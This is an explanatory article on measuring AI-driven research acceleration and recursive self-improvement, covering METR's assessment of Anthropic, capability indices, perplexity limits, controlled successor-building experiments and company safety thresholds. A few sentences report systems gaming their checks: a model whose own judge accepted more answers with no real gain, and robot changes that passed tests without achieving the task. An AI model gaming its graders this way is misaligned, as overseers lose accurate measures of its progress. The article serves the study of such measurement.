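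Estimates of how much more productive staff would have to be to double overall progress vary widely. Anthropic has said it would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, which would mean making staff about 40 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strongly doubts this and guesses that a factor of five would be enough. It interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying a factor of about eight. With estimates this far apart, a survey of productivity can't show how much faster a company's models are improving.

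### How fast the models improve

It is also possible to skip the work and measure the models it produces. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, using a statistical method called item response theory. In its usual form, the method predicts a model's result on a benchmark from the model's ability, θ, the benchmark's difficulty, d, and a slope, a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

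Suppose a is 0.1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 140. A model with an ability of 150 should score 73%, and one with an ability of 160 should score 88%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 170, they should score 12% and 27%. The statistical program uses thousands of such results to find the abilities and difficulties that fit them best. It can then compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from enough other models link those benchmarks.

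Anthropic has its own version of the index, which includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*. Most of these benchmarks are internal, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

The most thorough outside study of such a trend is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks, METR's researchers had access to internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They found that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae, METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the real figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

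Such estimates depend on which models are included. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is clearer with the unreleased models added. Including them raised the estimate from the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.9.

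The date at which an analyst splits the trend can matter even more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites two of Anthropic's calculations from the time of Mythos Preview. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times) with the split at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.28 times) with the split at Opus 4.6, released only a few months later. The later split leaves very few models after it, so one unusually good model has a large effect on the slope.

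The index also mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, which METR warns could exaggerate the real improvement. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test from November 2026 in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other companies speed up development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

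### Who or what caused the acceleration

A company's models may improve faster because its AI has become a better researcher, or because the company has hired more people, bought better data, or found a new method that its staff would have found without the AI. The capability trend looks the same in each case.

Progress across the industry has sped up before while AI was doing very little of the research, at least at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and laboratories began to focus on reinforcement learning. Claude was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code at the time.

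METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers this number very uncertain. If Anthropic's rate of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate would have risen by only 20% without the extra help from AI. That help would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2).

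Most of that help came from AI assisting people. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part, though METR saw signs that they would soon play a larger one. McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

### Effective compute and perplexity

Measuring effective compute can separate some of these causes. Suppose a company trains its new model with twice as much compute as the last one, using a training method that needs only a third as much compute for the same result. Its effective compute has grown sixfold. An AI system that does research had little to do with the doubling, because the company paid for the extra compute, but it may have found some or all of the improvements behind the threefold gain in efficiency. Separating its improvements from those that people found takes further work.

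Perplexity is simpler to calculate. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman brought it into the debate on 30 November 2026, when they proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and comes directly from the loss used in pretraining:

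perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Computing perplexity doesn't require a grader, and the measure doesn't saturate the way a benchmark can once a model answers every question correctly.

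Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a laboratory could stay within a perplexity limit while its models kept improving. For the same reason, a successor could surpass its creator at nearly every task without having a lower perplexity.

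### A direct test

A laboratory could test for a more capable successor directly by giving the creator a stated starting point, such as a base model, an existing training recipe and a fixed amount of compute, and telling it to build the best model it can. The creator and the new model would then take the same held-out tests, with the same tools and the same spending limit for each task. Control runs from the same starting point would replace the creator with an older AI model, a human team that uses no AI, or the existing recipe unchanged.

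Suppose the tests produce these percentages:

| Model tested | Mathematics | Software | Research questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The creator itself | 70 | 62 | 48 | 60 |
| Model built by the creator | 80 | 74 | 53 | 69 |
| Model built by an older AI | 76 | 68 | 48 | 64 |
| Model built by a human team | 74 | 70 | 54 | 66 |
| Model built with the unchanged recipe | 75 | 66 | 48 | 63 |

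The new model beats its creator in all three areas, by an average of 9 points. But the unchanged recipe also produced a model that beats the creator, by 3 points, probably because the base model was larger than the creator's. Only the other 6 points came from the creator's work. On research questions, the unchanged recipe brought no improvement, so the whole 5-point gain came from the creator's work.

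The older AI improved on the unchanged recipe by only one point, so the newer AI seems to be much better at building models. It also did better than the human team on average, though the human team's model was slightly better at research questions.

Luck could explain some of these differences, so every run needs repeating. Suppose the creator's three attempts have average scores of 68, 69 and 70, the human team's 64, 66 and 68, and the unchanged recipe's 62, 63 and 64. The creator's lead over the unchanged recipe is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 8, so the creator almost certainly made a difference. Its lead over the human team is 3 points, with an interval from about −1 to 7, so three attempts are too few to show that it is better than the human team.

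Researchers rarely repeat the whole process. Chen and colleagues found that only 22% of the 90 studies describing their own systems as recursively self-improving tested the results of two or more complete reruns. Testing one finished system many times does not replace these reruns, because that system may have come from a lucky run.

The control runs must also have the same resources as the creator. If the creator spends 10,000 GPU-hours on experiments before its final training run, the unchanged recipe should get an extra 10,000 as well. The laboratory could use them to train several models with different random starts and keep the one that does best on the development tests. Chen and colleagues call such a control a budget-matched comparator. Without one, the creator may get credit for improvements that anyone could have achieved with the same compute.

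The grader needs to be independent as well. Even a test made up entirely of new questions can mislead if the AI that marks the answers shares the errors of the AI that guided the training. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model learned from its own judgements. Its judge accepted more and more of its answers, but a hidden check found no increase in correct answers. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task it was meant to learn.

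Held-out questions also lose their value if a laboratory uses them to choose between versions. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which Sun and colleagues developed a stricter rule for deciding which versions to keep. Existing methods had promoted versions that were not real improvements in up to 20.7% of cases, and the new rule reduced this to zero in their experiments.

A frontier laboratory is unlikely to pay for every control at full scale. It could run them on smaller models and check whether the differences hold at several sizes. But a small model won't surpass a frontier creator, so these runs could only measure how much the creator's work contributes. The laboratory could instead use an older, weaker AI as the creator, which would make a more capable successor much cheaper to train. It would be hard to find a model that is weak enough to surpass cheaply but skilled enough to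 do the research.

### Testing a second generation

To continue the process, the new model also has to be a good creator. The swap test that Chen and colleagues recommend can compare it with the original creator. To show that the gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations, find that the advantage grew with each new creator, and report the total cost.

As a simpler control, many studies compare a run in which the improver (the system that proposes the changes) can change with a run in which it stays fixed. This shows whether changing the improver helps over a whole run, but it doesn't show that the later improver is better, because by then the two runs are working on different systems.

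Robotics researchers face a similar problem. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that no robot study they reviewed had isolated a gain from recursion. They use the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. Engineers can correct its movements, or the system can revise the robot's learning procedure. The system may also keep "repair knowledge", a record of why earlier repairs worked. The process is recursive only if this knowledge improves the next revision and the improved system then helps produce its own next improvement. Luo and colleagues propose a two-round experiment with controls to look for such a gain.

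For language models, the laboratory could keep the notes from the first project and run the second round with and without them. Suppose the original creator and the new model both build from the same starting point as before, and the resulting models have these average scores:

| Creator in the second round | Without the notes | With the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Original creator | 69 | 72 |
| New model | 71 | 75 |

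If the laboratory compared only the results of 69 and 75, it would credit the new creator with the whole 6-point gain. The notes alone raised the original creator's result by 3 points, the new creator alone added 2, and using them together added the remaining point. The laboratory can measure the two effects separately by changing only the notes or only the creator in each comparison.

### The companies' thresholds

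AI companies' safety frameworks set levels of research ability that call for stronger safeguards. Some of these levels concern how well AI can do a researcher's work, and others concern how quickly better models appear. The definitions below paraphrase the companies' 2025 frameworks:

| Company | Doing or assisting research | Faster progress in models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Critical: produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
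| Anthropic | Can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company | Brings two years' average growth in effective compute, at the 2018–2024 rate, within one year |
| Google DeepMind | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically |

OpenAI's Critical level also covers an AI that is a superhuman research scientist, even if no faster generation of models has appeared yet.

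None of these definitions compares a new model with the AI that made it. A company could reach one of the levels for faster progress while AI assists and people still make the decisive improvements. An AI could also build a more capable successor, but too slowly to reach any of those levels.

In July 2026, OpenAI determined that none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached its High level for self-improvement. METR had judged in June that Sol was below Critical. GPT-6 Astra later scored below OpenAI's indicator for High on the company's debugging test.

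It is less clear whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have done so. METR's estimate of two years' progress in one resembles the 2025 definition, but METR measured index scores against a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, while the definition uses effective compute and an earlier baseline. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration under way at the time.

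In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands. McCandlish also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.
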